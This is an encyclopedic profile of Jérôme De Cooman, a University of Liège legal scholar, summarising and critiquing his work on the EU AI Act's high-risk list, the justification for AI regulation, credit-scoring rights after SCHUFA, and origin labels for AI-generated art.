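# Jérôme De Cooman: legal scholar of AI regulation and competition law at the University of Liège

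## Who is Jérôme De Cooman, and what does he do at Liège?

Jérôme De Cooman is a Belgian legal scholar at the University of Liège. He writes about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He also writes about how AI affects competition law, the rules against cartels and abuses of market power.

He is best known for two arguments. The first is that the Act's list of "high-risk" systems leaves out other dangerous systems. The second is that competition authorities need safeguards, which the Act might not impose, when they use software to look for cartels (secret agreements between competitors to fix prices, share markets or rig bids). Lamadrid (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winner and Finalists of Chillin’Competition’s 3rd Rubén Perea Award* that the work on cartels won him the award, a prize for competition lawyers and economists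 under 30.

### Career and posts

De Cooman holds a Master of Laws from Liège (2017) and a Master of Management Sciences from HEC Liège, the university's business school (2018). He became a junior researcher at the Liège Competition and Innovation Institute (LCII) in 2018, according to his profile there, *DE COOMAN Jérôme*. The LCII, founded in 2013, studies how competition and innovation affect each other. Its researchers come from both the law school and HEC, and its stated method is to test the intuitions of legislators and judges against statistics and economics. De Cooman's degrees in law and management suit this approach, and some of his later work is as much economics as law.

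He was also a teaching assistant in European law while he wrote his doctorate. His supervisors were Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel, a professor of EU law at Liège, and Nicolas Petit, a competition lawyer at the European University Institute in Florence. The project began as a comparison of risk-based and rights-based regulation, with biotechnology and environmental law as test cases. He defended his thesis, *The AI Act as a regulatory framework for technology*, on 31 May 2024. It is about the reasons the EU gives for regulating and whether those reasons fit together in the AI Act.

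An earlier paper from the same research won the Best Junior Paper Award in November 2021 at a conference of CRIDS, a research centre on information, law and society at the University of Namur. According to LCII's *DE COOMAN Jérôme* (2021), the paper treats "regulation by design" as any change in human or technological behaviour made through code or data. On this view, coders become regulators of a kind, and De Cooman asked how the law can keep control over them.

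De Cooman is best described as a *premier assistant* at the University of Liège. The newest university page that states his rank, JUST-AI's *Governance Board*, updated on 7 November 2025, lists him as "Research Professor (Premier Assistant)". However, *premier assistant*, literally "first assistant", is a rank among the research and teaching staff of French-speaking Belgian universities, not a professorial chair. His September 2025 slides, *De la nécessité d’une règle d’origine en droit de l’Union européenne générative*, give only the French title. The LCII profile still lists him as a doctoral student, and BSC Brussels repeats its text. He was still affiliated with Liège in June 2026, when he presented *Harmonised, yet Fragmented* (De Cooman, 2026), on the AI Act's concept of a "criminal offence", at a public law conference in Dublin.

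That board governs JUST-AI, a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence at Liège ("Jean Monnet" is the EU's funding label for university work on European integration). Its director is Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal researcher who also chaired De Cooman's thesis jury. JUST-AI studies procedural fairness in disputes about AI, and much of this work concerns evidence. A person wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm must prove harm and causation, often without access to the process that produced the refusal. The centre studies how courts can deal with this problem, and whether EU legislation gives litigants the access and explanations they need. One of its projects, PROXAI, includes a worldwide public consultation on what people would need for a fair trial in such cases.

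### The work with Nicolas Petit

De Cooman and Petit wrote together before De Cooman had written his thesis. In 2018 they wrote "Les données personnelles : mythes et réalités" ("Personal data: myths and realities"), part of a study on privacy and big data for the Centre Jean Gol, the think tank of Belgium's French-speaking liberal party. In 2020 they circulated a working paper on legal models for regulating AI, which became a chapter, "Models of Law and Regulation for AI", in a Routledge handbook in 2021.

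By then Petit was also one of his supervisors. The university's notice of the Namur prize, *Jérôme De Cooman reçoit le 'Best Junior Paper Award'*, names both Petit and Van Cleynenbreugel in that role in November 2021. He and Petit published another article together in 2023, a year before the defence. They have stayed connected through teaching, as Petit is the Liège contact for an executive programme on which De Cooman lectures. In 2025 De Cooman's co-author was Grozdanovski.

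### Teaching

His own course for 2026–27 is *Advanced European Artificial Intelligence Law* (code DROI8071-1), twenty hours of lectures in the second semester for master's students in law. He is its only lecturer. The course starts with the AI Act but spends much of its time on other areas of law. The competition part covers algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software aligns rivals' prices, as well as algorithmic price discrimination and the use of AI to detect cartels. The intellectual property part covers authors' rights when developers train models on their works, and whether copyright can protect what a model produces. An online course on AI law is in development, and students will be invited to complete it if it is ready in time.

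The course is new in this form. A year earlier, the same course code belonged to *IP, Data & Competition Law*, a thirty-five-hour course that De Cooman taught with Grozdanovski and the copyright scholar Julien Cabay. Ten of those hours covered the AI Act.

He also teaches the *European law, (big) data and artificial intelligence applications seminar* with Grozdanovski, which has twenty-four hours of teaching in the first semester. Its students come from law, political science, data science and computer engineering. The seminar starts with the question of why anyone should regulate a new technology. It then presents the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as the model for later rules, and covers the AI Act and then liability for harm.

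He teaches practitioners in Brussels. The *Executive master in Law and Artificial Intelligence* for 2026–27 lists him among thirteen lecturers in a block on particular industries and professions, from healthcare and finance to legal services. At the Brussels Study Center he teaches competition enforcement and AI in judicial proceedings, according to *Fairness in the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, UC Davis School of Law's notice of a talk he gave to the school.

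### Fairness, credit scores and the art market

De Cooman's talk at Davis was about fairness, which the AI Act rarely mentions, though other EU laws on digital markets invoke it often. He argues that the Act still contains fairness under the names of non-discrimination, which concerns the outcome a person gets, and accountability or "answerability", which concerns who must justify a decision and to whom. He develops both ideas in a 2025 book chapter, *Lost in translation*.

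The Act leaves much of its technical detail to harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. If fairness is implicit in the Act's requirements, standards bodies will in effect decide what counts as fair. In his slides for a Paris lecture, *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité* (2025), De Cooman tests that arrangement against three kinds of legitimacy: who takes part, how well the procedure works and how good the results are. His colleague Julien Bois raised the same worry more bluntly at a JUST-AI colloquium, asking how far a few engineers should define fairness for thousands of people, according to the University of Liège's *Protecting individuals in the age of AI*.

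De Cooman and Grozdanovski also edited a 2025 issue of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* on individual safeguards. Their introduction, *Individual safeguards in the era of AI*, divides the subject into fair algorithms, fair regulation and fair procedures.

*(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA*, his most closely argued piece on safeguards, is about credit and appeared in the 2024 volume of a Belgian technology law review. Page proofs also carry the name of the lawyer Marie Dejaer, who by agreement did not sign the article. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a person called OQ in the case because of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it had used, and the company disclosed the score and a general account of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also said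 that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision.

That last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. If the score was not a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the score is itself a decision when the lender relies on it entirely or almost entirely.

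De Cooman then asks how the AI Act affects this victory. The Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, so it requires effective human oversight. But once a person really examines each file before the decision, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, and Article 22 no longer applies. He argues that the applicant then also loses the GDPR's right to information about the logic of the system. Article 86 of the AI Act instead gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the part the system played in the decision. OQ could therefore learn that the score strongly influenced the bank's decision without learning why the score was low.

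The argument depends on a human reviewing each case individually before the decision is made. If a clerk approves every score without reading it, Article 22 still applies. But when the review meets this condition, the result is odd, because a lender that takes human review seriously owes its customers less information about the scoring. One can reply that the customer has gained a human reviewer, which may be worth more than a description of an algorithm. That does little for someone who suspects that the data were wrong, which was OQ's complaint.

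De Cooman also studies generative AI and the art market, where he draws on his management degree. In slides from September 2025, he borrows the "lemons problem" from economics. Suppose a human-made picture is worth 20 to a buyer and a machine-made one 10, but buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer who thinks each equally likely will pay 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. Sellers of machine-made work gain 5 by not disclosing its origin, while human artists lose 5 and either leave the market or lower their quality.

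He proposes a label of origin modelled on customs law, which treats goods as coming from the country where they last underwent substantial processing. A picture would count as human-made only if the human contribution was substantial compared with the machine's. He links this test to Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic content but exempts tools that do not "substantially alter" the user's input.

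De Cooman concedes that the price gap between human and machine art still needs empirical support. The customs test also risks being circular if it settles attribution by measuring the value that each stage of production adds. His own example of *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for $60 in the 1950s and for $450.3 million in 2017 after experts had authenticated it, suggests that much of the value in art comes from the attribution.

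### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it attaches heavier rules to greater risk. The four levels are these:

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Ban |
| High-risk systems | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking | Lawful only if the system meets mandatory requirements |
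| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Any system outside the levels above | No special regime; existing law such as the GDPR, and voluntary codes |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of rules.

*Commentaire du Règlement UE sur l'intelligence artificielle* (De Cooman, 2025) sets out, article by article, the two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product covered by EU product safety legislation, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess the product before sale. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

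A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

De Cooman applies the rules to judges who consult ChatGPT, as judges in Colombia and the Netherlands have done. The Dutch court used it to estimate damages for lost sunlight. Such use could count as a narrow procedural task or as help with the judgment itself. The distinction matters because a user who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider.

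The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems also have duties, and some must register the system and assess its impact on fundamental rights.

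Little of this is binding yet for Annex III systems. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Annex III requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but Chambers reported that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027.

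## What should justify a law on AI?

The AI Act imposes heavier duties where the risk is greater. A legislature may also regulate AI to correct a market failure, protect a right or enforce an ethical principle. Each reason calls for different evidence and leads to different rules. De Cooman has worked on the choice among these reasons since 2020, first with Petit and then in his thesis.

### Four models

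Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, describe four ways lawyers approach the subject. They say much more about each model's weaknesses than its strengths.

A lawmaker who follows the "black letter" model starts with existing law and asks how it applies to an AI system. If an AI system composes a song, for example, the lawmaker asks whether the song passes the courts' tests of originality for copyright, and who would own the rights. This approach takes the purposes of the law into account. Legislatures gave companies legal personality to promote trade, so a lawmaker can ask whether giving it to AI systems would do the same. But lawyers need facts to apply the law to, and when a technology is new they often take them from science fiction. Most science fiction written before 2000 imagined that people in 2015–2025 would have flying cars rather than self-driving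 ones. Lawyers who had prepared for that future would have produced "a detailed, useless law of flying cars". Existing law also mainly regulates how people treat machines and has few rules on how machines treat people.

Under the "emergent" model, lawyers start from the technology and ask whether it creates problems so new that they need their own branch of law. For example, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum wrote an article on whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. The answer depends mainly on what the machine can do. The model brings up topics that black letter lawyers miss, such as licensing and taxation, and it prompts lawyers to consider building legal rules into a system in advance. But it often produces redundant law. Ordinary liability rules, for instance, already cover damage that a robot gardener causes while mowing a lawn.

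Petit and De Cooman also argue more generally that laws for AI will tend to copy laws for humans because AI imitates human conduct. This argument is less convincing than the gardener example. A credit-scoring system does the same job as a bank clerk, but it can repeat one error for every applicant at every bank that uses it.

A lawmaker who follows the ethical model derives rules from moral principles. For example, if a murderer asks an AI home assistant where its owner is, the assistant must answer truthfully if honesty is an absolute duty, but should lie if only consequences matter. Few people object to the model's aims, and its principles can be reused for other technologies. Most principles in AI ethics, for instance, come from medical ethics. However, companies can use ethical codes to delay binding laws, or move their research to countries with weak standards.

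People also disagree about ethics. Petit and De Cooman cite the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The answers fell into three broad regional clusters, which Petit and De Cooman take as confirmation that there is no universal ethics. But the clusters show only that people's preferences differ, and legislatures still pass laws on taxes and criminal punishment even though people disagree about both.

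Under the risk regulation model, lawmakers try to prevent harm by reducing its probability or severity. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for instance, proposed five levels of risk, with no special rules at the bottom and bans at the top. The response is therefore proportionate to the risk, and lawmakers can act before anyone gets hurt. The precautionary principle allows them to act even when scientists cannot calculate the probability of a disaster.

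The weakness is that an accident can prompt "knee-jerk regulation". After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes decided to abandon nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. Petit and De Cooman expect a similar reaction if an AI autopilot crashes an airliner. The public might demand human pilots even if they crash more often.

### A fifth model

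Their own proposal starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on third parties. Petit (2017), in *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, had already suggested matching the legal response to three types of externality:

| Type | Properties | Example of harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Personal, random, rare or endurable | A robot gardener mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide | Courts apply existing law afterwards |
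| Systemic | Widespread in a population, predictable, frequent or unsustainable | Data-hungry systems reduce everyone's privacy | Lawmakers consider new rules and test them first |
| Existential | Global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal | Autonomous weapons lead to permanent war | Lawmakers act in advance, with expert advice |

One property is enough for a discrete or systemic externality, while an existential one needs all four.

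The model is graduated because both legislation and litigation have drawbacks. Interest groups can capture legislation. Insurers, for example, have reason to lobby for compulsory driver insurance even when cars drive themselves and it makes more sense to hold manufacturers liable. Lawmakers also know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, but once they understand it, it may be too entrenched to change (the Collingridge dilemma). Yet Petit and De Cooman think that leaving everything to the courts would be worse, since uncertainty about liability also discourages investment. For systemic externalities, they want trials in limited areas, such as Japan's "Tokku" zones, where manufacturers test robots on public roads.

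When a self-driving car malfunctions and seriously injures a bystander, the harm is personal, random and rare, so the victim should sue under ordinary liability law. If the same defect caused crashes across a whole fleet, the harm would be frequent and predictable, and lawmakers should consider special rules. But Petit and De Cooman say the single crash fits neither category, because it affects the victim's family and raises wider doubts about the technology. The crash is discrete by their own definition, and they hesitate because of public concern, which is not on their list of properties. This is a serious gap, since public concern after one accident is what leads to knee-jerk regulation in their autopilot example.

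They call the model "externalities with a moral twist" because deciding whether an effect is good or bad takes a moral judgment. For example, machines that replace workers may lower prices but raise unemployment, and lawmakers must judge which matters more. Existential externalities also include acts that destroy a society's ethical foundations, even if nobody dies. But the model has no method for making these judgments, so, like the ethical model, it doesn't resolve disagreements about them.

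The argument about existential threats also goes too far. Petit and De Cooman point out that failing to prevent extinction is irreversible, whereas acting against an imaginary threat usually is not. They conclude that this excuses every mistaken precaution. By that reasoning, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can justify any ban, however unlikely the catastrophe or harmful the ban.

### What lawmakers can learn from Asimov

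Politicians have taken ideas from science fiction. The European Parliament referred to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in a 2017 resolution, and a French member of parliament proposed in 2020 to add them to the preamble of the constitution. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans, and the Third requires it to protect itself. Each law gives way to the ones before it.

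De Cooman and Petit (2023) object in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that Asimov's stories are about the Three Laws failing. In "Runaround" (1942), two scientists on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to produce oxygen. The selenium pool is dangerous, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's Third Law because the robot is expensive. The scientists gave the order casually, which weakens the Second Law. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance, while the scientists' oxygen runs low.

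De Cooman and Petit draw seven lessons from Asimov. Two are about how to read science fiction. Its technical predictions are worth attention when they stay close to real science, and its account of how societies react to technology is useful more generally, because writers often model it on history. A third is that societies resist new technology at first but hardly ever give it up. The other four concern "regulation by design", or building rules into the technology itself. People will inevitably try it, it will sometimes fail, experts will have to deal with the failures, and it cannot replace ordinary law.

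For the last lesson, they use the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's distinction between laws of nature, which describe what will happen, and legal rules, which prescribe what ought to happen and which people can break. Asimov's laws resemble laws of nature because his robots cannot choose to break them. The comparison fits hand-written code better than current AI models, which learn from data and can fail to follow instructions. But this strengthens the case for ordinary law, since a built-in rule that a system can break is an even poorer substitute for it.

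Asimov's stories are weak evidence about how often built-in rules fail, because their plots depend on the rules failing. They are more useful for showing how a sensible set of rules can go wrong. The closeness-to-science test is also hard to apply. De Cooman and Petit use it to warn lawmakers against worrying too soon about artificial general intelligence, partly because researchers struggled to make autonomous machines cooperate. Their warning was based on the AI of 2022, and it conflicts with their fifth model, under which lawmakers should not wait just because an existential threat is improbable.

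### Does the AI Act have a coherent justification?

The university provides the full text of De Cooman's thesis only on request, but the abstract and the publicly available slides from two Paris lectures set out the main argument.

The thesis distinguishes four kinds of regulation. In the usual senses of the terms, economic regulation makes markets work better, while social regulation pursues goals that even a well-functioning market may not achieve, such as decent working conditions. Rights-based regulation gives effect to fundamental rights, and risk regulation prevents or limits harm.

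These categories overlap. De Cooman (2023), in *La réglementation de l’intelligence artificielle en Europe*, notes that one could describe competition law as regulating the risk of cartels, or environmental law as correcting externalities. He therefore looks at the standards a law sets. A rule that makes products interoperable is economic, while one that caps the amount of a dangerous substance is risk regulation.

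The thesis then turns to Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of its internal market. De Cooman finds that laws under this article often implicitly combine several rationales, which do not always fit together. He concludes that the AI Act has the same defect.

In his lecture slides, *La construction du Règlement UE sur l’intelligence artificielle*, De Cooman (2024) tests three possible justifications for the AI Act, starting with risk. EU courts expect risk regulation to rest on science. When Germany kept out beer with additives, the Court of Justice held that it had to show that the particular additives were dangerous, given international research and German drinking habits, and could not just appeal to the dangers of additives in general. The courts have also treated scientific assessment as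 a safeguard against arbitrary measures by the EU's own institutions. De Cooman argues that the Commission made no proper risk analysis for the AI Act, though whether this is right depends on the Commission's evidence for the high-risk list. Risk therefore cannot justify the Act, even though the Act regulates it.

Perhaps the real aim is to protect fundamental rights, since the Act largely defines risk as a threat to them. This would explain the lack of measurement, because nobody can set a numerical limit on loss of privacy. But a rights-based law usually gives people rights that they can use. The GDPR, for instance, lets them see their data and sometimes have it erased. The AI Act gives individuals very few rights. It relies on technical standards written by private bodies, and manufacturers mostly check their own compliance.

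The internal market is the justification that best fits the AI Act. Article 114 is the correct legal basis for a market law, and the Act harmonises national rules so fully that member states generally cannot adopt stricter ones, except to protect workers. De Cooman calls the Act a "pot-pourri réglementaire" (regulatory potpourri). It has the structure of a market law but the content of a risk law, and it sometimes prioritises the market and sometimes fundamental rights.

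A law with several aims is not necessarily a bad law, but the mixture does some harm here, most clearly where the Act combines full harmonisation with the protection of rights. If the Act fails to cover a dangerous use of AI, a member state that wants to protect its citizens may be unable to fill the gap. A market rationale supports that result, because different national rules would divide the market, but a rights rationale counts against it. A legislator who had to state both aims would also have to say which one prevails. The mixture also makes the Act harder to review, because it is unclear whether a court should require scientific evidence of risk or a fair balance between rights.

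The AI Act's lack of individual rights is weaker evidence. The GDPR also has both market and rights aims, since it lets personal data move freely within the EU while protecting it, and it still gives people enforceable rights. The AI Act's drafters could have done the same. The failure comes from what they chose to put in the Act, and a clearer statement of reasons would not by itself have changed that.

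EU law also gives legislators a reason to mix rationales. Article 114(3) requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers when it proposes market laws. The EU can act only where the treaties give it power, so a legislature that wants to protect people from AI has good reason to present its law as a market measure.

The politics behind the law supports the same conclusion. In De Cooman's account, the Commission cared most about the market, the Council about national security and the Parliament about fundamental rights. The first recital (an introductory statement of reasons) in the 2021 proposal began with the internal market. A 2023 version, from before the final negotiations, began with "human-centric" AI and the protection of health, safety and rights, and mentioned the market only after them. Institutions can agree on a law's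 text while disagreeing about its purpose, and requiring these three to rank their purposes might have prevented any agreement.

De Cooman proposes that legislators state their rationales explicitly when they design a law and check that the rationales fit together. He makes specific suggestions for the AI Act and outlines a framework for analysing other EU technology laws. His proposal seems most realistic for the Commission's first draft, before the bargaining starts. The Commission could state which aim each group of rules serves and what evidence supports it. Later compromises might still make the aims less clear, but readers could see what had changed.

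### AI art as an economic case

De Cooman's work on art shows what a law with a single, explicit rationale might look like. The rationale is the lemons problem, which the economist George Akerlof first described in the market for used cars. In *When Art Becomes a Lemon*, De Cooman (2023) credits Petit with the proposed solution, a rule of origin for art.

The argument holds only if buyers cannot tell human art from machine-made art and would pay more for human art if they could. De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market*, offers three kinds of evidence for the price gap, including a 2020 experiment in which people judged art less favourably when they thought a machine had made it. Works that copyright does not protect should also earn their makers less.

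His last evidence is a set of five auctions. *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-made picture, sold in 2018 for about $432,000, more than 43 times its high estimate. Of the next four works, two sold within their estimates, one sold for about a third above its estimate and one did not sell. De Cooman admits that five sales cannot establish a trend. They also date from 2018–2020, before text-to-image generators became widely available. The experiment measured opinions of art, not prices. He expects the art market to pay human artists too little, not to collapse.

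Still, the argument can be tested. The economic case for a label would disappear if buyers paid the same for human-made and machine-made art when they knew which was which. A label also fits the problem, because it gives buyers the missing information and leaves them free to buy machine-made art.

Mixed authorship makes the label difficult. Jason Allen, who won an art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made in the image generator Midjourney, said he had produced around 900 versions of it. Calling the result machine-made puts it in the same class as a picture from a one-sentence prompt. De Cooman's customs-based test would compare the work before and after the human intervention to determine how much the person added. He doubts that merely sorting or assembling a machine's output would be enough. The comparison works best when a person edits a finished image, but in a case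 like Allen's, most of the human effort goes into the prompts, before there is an image to compare.

The EU now has its own labelling duty. The 2021 proposal required only users of deepfakes to disclose them. Article 50(2) of the final Act instead requires providers to apply machine-readable marks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period has just ended.

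This duty may do little for art buyers. The mark is machine-readable rather than visible, so a buyer needs software or an expert to find it. De Cooman accepts that skilled users can remove watermarks but thinks average users are unlikely to manage it. But sellers who want to pass off machine art as human have the strongest reason to learn how, and one skilled person can write a tool for everyone else. A missing mark therefore does not prove that a human made the work. De Cooman suggests that experts could look for signs of removal and that honest artists could film themselves at work. As he says, filming suits painters better than writers. AI can now generate video too.

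Article 50(2) also differs from De Cooman's test in that it depends on how much the machine changed rather than how much the human contributed. It exempts tools that do not "substantially alter" the user's input but leaves that threshold undefined. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. EU Legal Studies, the Liège unit where he works, describes consumer deception as the rationale and cites Recital 133 of the Act, but that recital also mentions misinformation, fraud and impersonation. A small AI edit to a painting hardly matters if the aim is to protect art buyers, but a small edit to a news photograph can matter a great deal if the aim is to prevent misinformation.

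## Why does he say the AI Act's high-risk list is flawed?

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In *Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems*, De Cooman (2022) criticised how the 2021 proposal classified them. He objected to the Commission's choice of systems and to the "astounding complexity" of the definition. His main objection was to the systems the Commission left out.

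### The Humpty Dumpty fallacy

The Commission wanted duties to match risk. It chose an exhaustive list of high-risk systems over a general test that would apply to every system. It treated systems that were not on the list, and that faced no ban or transparency duty, as "non-high-risk". For these systems, the proposal only encouraged developers and users to follow voluntary codes of conduct.

De Cooman replies that a system's absence from the list shows only that the Commission did not list it. The absence would be evidence of low risk only if the Commission had examined the system and found little danger.

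He calls this mistake the "Humpty Dumpty fallacy", after Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and tells Alice that his words mean whatever he chooses. The Commission can likewise choose what "high-risk" means in a regulation, but its choice does not change how dangerous a system is. De Cooman says only that the Commission comes "dangerously close" to the fallacy.

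There is a good reason to have a list: it tells companies in advance whether they have duties, whereas under a general test they would have to guess how a court would rate their systems. Other laws, such as the GDPR, still apply to systems outside the list. The fallacy arises only when someone treats a system's legal category as a finding about how dangerous it is. The European Commission still encourages that reading by calling the lowest of the four levels "minimal or no risk" on its web page *AI Act*.

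De Cooman also argues that public fear and selective attention influence which risks lawmakers regulate. This is another reason not to read the list as a ranking of dangers. For instance, police use of facial recognition alarms many people who never think about the software that recommends videos to them.

He doubts that voluntary codes can fill the gap, and companies do have a financial reason not to follow them. A company that follows a code pays for testing and documentation that its competitors can skip, and the companies with the most dangerous systems would have to spend the most. A code may still attract developers who sell to cautious customers such as hospitals, but people who use free apps rarely ask for proof that the software is safe.

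### Recommender systems

De Cooman gives two examples of potentially dangerous systems outside the list: recommender systems for consumers and the software that competition authorities use to find cartels. A recommender system predicts what someone will watch, read or buy, and ranks the options accordingly. The Commission left these systems to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which was still a proposal when De Cooman wrote. The DSA duties he discusses applied only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

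Suppose a video app has 10 million monthly users in the EU and 300 employees. Its recommender picks videos to maximise viewing time. A man watches a few videos about extreme fasting, and the system learns that he will keep watching if it shows him more.

The 2021 proposal did not require the developer to assess this risk, check the quality of the training data or give an employee the power to stop the system. High-risk systems had to meet such requirements, and De Cooman argues that these could have solved the problem here if the AI Act had applied. The DSA proposal did not help either, because it required only the largest platforms to explain how they ranked content, offer a ranking without profiling and assess the risks of their services.

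The final DSA, which the EU adopted in October 2022, closed part of this gap:

| Duty | At least 45 million monthly EU users | The video app with 10 million | A small company below 45 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protect the privacy and safety of minors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offer a ranking without profiling | Yes | No | No |
| Assess and reduce risks to society | Yes | No | No |
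| Pay for an independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements | No | No | No |

Here, a small company means one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The DSA's platform rules also cover only services that publish content or offers from their users, so a shop that recommends only its own stock has none of these duties, however many customers it has.

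The man can now read in the app's terms and conditions that his viewing history affects what he sees. But the DSA does not entitle him to a feed without profiling, and the company does not have to study how its feed affects people like him. The AI Act's ban on manipulation might apply, but only in an extreme case. So De Cooman's criticism still holds for the most demanding duties, though the law now partly regulates the app's recommender.

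The Commission can reply that the DSA covers the platforms where harm spreads furthest and spares smaller companies the cost of audits. This argument makes sense for harm to society, such as disinformation before an election. It is less convincing for harm to individuals. The AI Act also doesn't normally use size as a criterion. For example, it treats software that sorts CVs as high-risk however many applications an employer receives.

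Article 7 also allows the Commission to add a use to the list in Annex III without new legislation if it is at least as risky as the uses already there. But the new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and a recommender for videos or shopping fits none of them easily. Adding an area would require new legislation.

In June 2023, the Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to Annex III, but the final Act left them out. Even the Parliament's version would not have helped the man in the example, because it covered only platforms that already had the DSA's strictest duties.

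However, not all of the AI Act's requirements would suit recommender systems. Nobody can review every ranking a video app produces the way a bank employee can review a loan decision. Risk assessment and testing would probably do more for the app's users than human oversight of individual recommendations.

### How much evidence supported the list?

The Commission could defend the residual class more easily if it had evidence that the systems on its list were more dangerous than the rest. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, looked for that evidence in two public consultations held before the proposal. They judged the Commission against its 2015 promise to base laws on evidence. They also cited the 2011 *Monsanto* judgment, in which the Court of Justice said that regulators without conclusive evidence of harm should rely on the best available evidence.

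The larger consultation was about the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The paper called an AI application high-risk if it met two conditions: companies or authorities used it in a sector where significant risks were likely, and they used it in a way that was likely to create such risks. The consultation drew 1,216 responses:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should new compulsory requirements cover only high-risk applications? | 37.66% | 27.22% |
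| Do you agree with the White Paper's definition of high-risk? | 21.63% | 4.52% |

Another 63.08% did not answer the question about the definition. In their written comments, respondents tended to prefer separate rules for each sector.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the evidence did not support three of the Commission's choices: proposing one law for all sectors, building on the White Paper's definition, and assuming that the danger from AI rises in four steps. They think the Commission had already chosen its policy and used the consultations largely to validate it.

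The figures on the definition are weaker evidence than they seem. Grozdanovski and De Cooman stress that only a minority agreed with it, but about 83% of those who answered yes or no said yes, and people who skipped the question did not reject the definition. The smaller consultation, with 131 responses, also gave the Commission some support. By Grozdanovski and De Cooman's own count, around 45% of respondents wanted to limit mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, and fewer than 5% saw no need for a new law.

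Consultations also collect opinions rather than measure harm. Even if all 1,216 respondents had approved the definition, the Commission would still not have known how often recruitment software discriminates. The responses are more useful for showing what people worried about, including AI that analyses and manipulates human behaviour. That concern is close to the complaint about recommenders.

In their slides for *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022), Grozdanovski and De Cooman name other sources the Commission had, including an external study of AI risks, five closed expert workshops, a literature review and a list of 132 AI uses from a draft technical report. They mark the study and the workshop data as unavailable, so they cannot show that the Commission had no good evidence, only that it did not explain how its evidence led to its list. That is a serious fault in itself, since EU institutions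 must give reasons for their laws so that courts can review them.

The Commission's own impact assessment, quoted in the slides, best supports their argument. The Commission wrote that evidence of individual legal challenges and rights violations was growing, but that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was "scarce". It blamed this on a lack of data and of ways to monitor the technology.

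The Commission could still regulate, because EU courts allow preventive laws when evidence is weak, as Grozdanovski and De Cooman accept. A law that makes companies monitor their systems is also a sensible response to a lack of monitoring. But if the Commission could not measure the harm from the uses it knew best, it had little basis for claiming that unlisted systems pose little risk.

The AI Act may also prolong this lack of knowledge. It will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but it places no such duties on developers of systems in the residual class. The Commission will therefore learn least about the systems it might need to add to the high-risk list.

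In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that evidence played a small role because threats to fundamental rights are hard to measure. They say the drafters relied instead on the EU's values and on consistency with its existing laws.

This gives the Commission a better defence than claiming to have measured the risks. The list becomes a judgement about which rights matter most and where AI threatens them. But researchers can still gather evidence about rights, for example by counting how often a recruitment system rejects qualified women or how many people lose a benefit because of a software error.

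### The law in 2026

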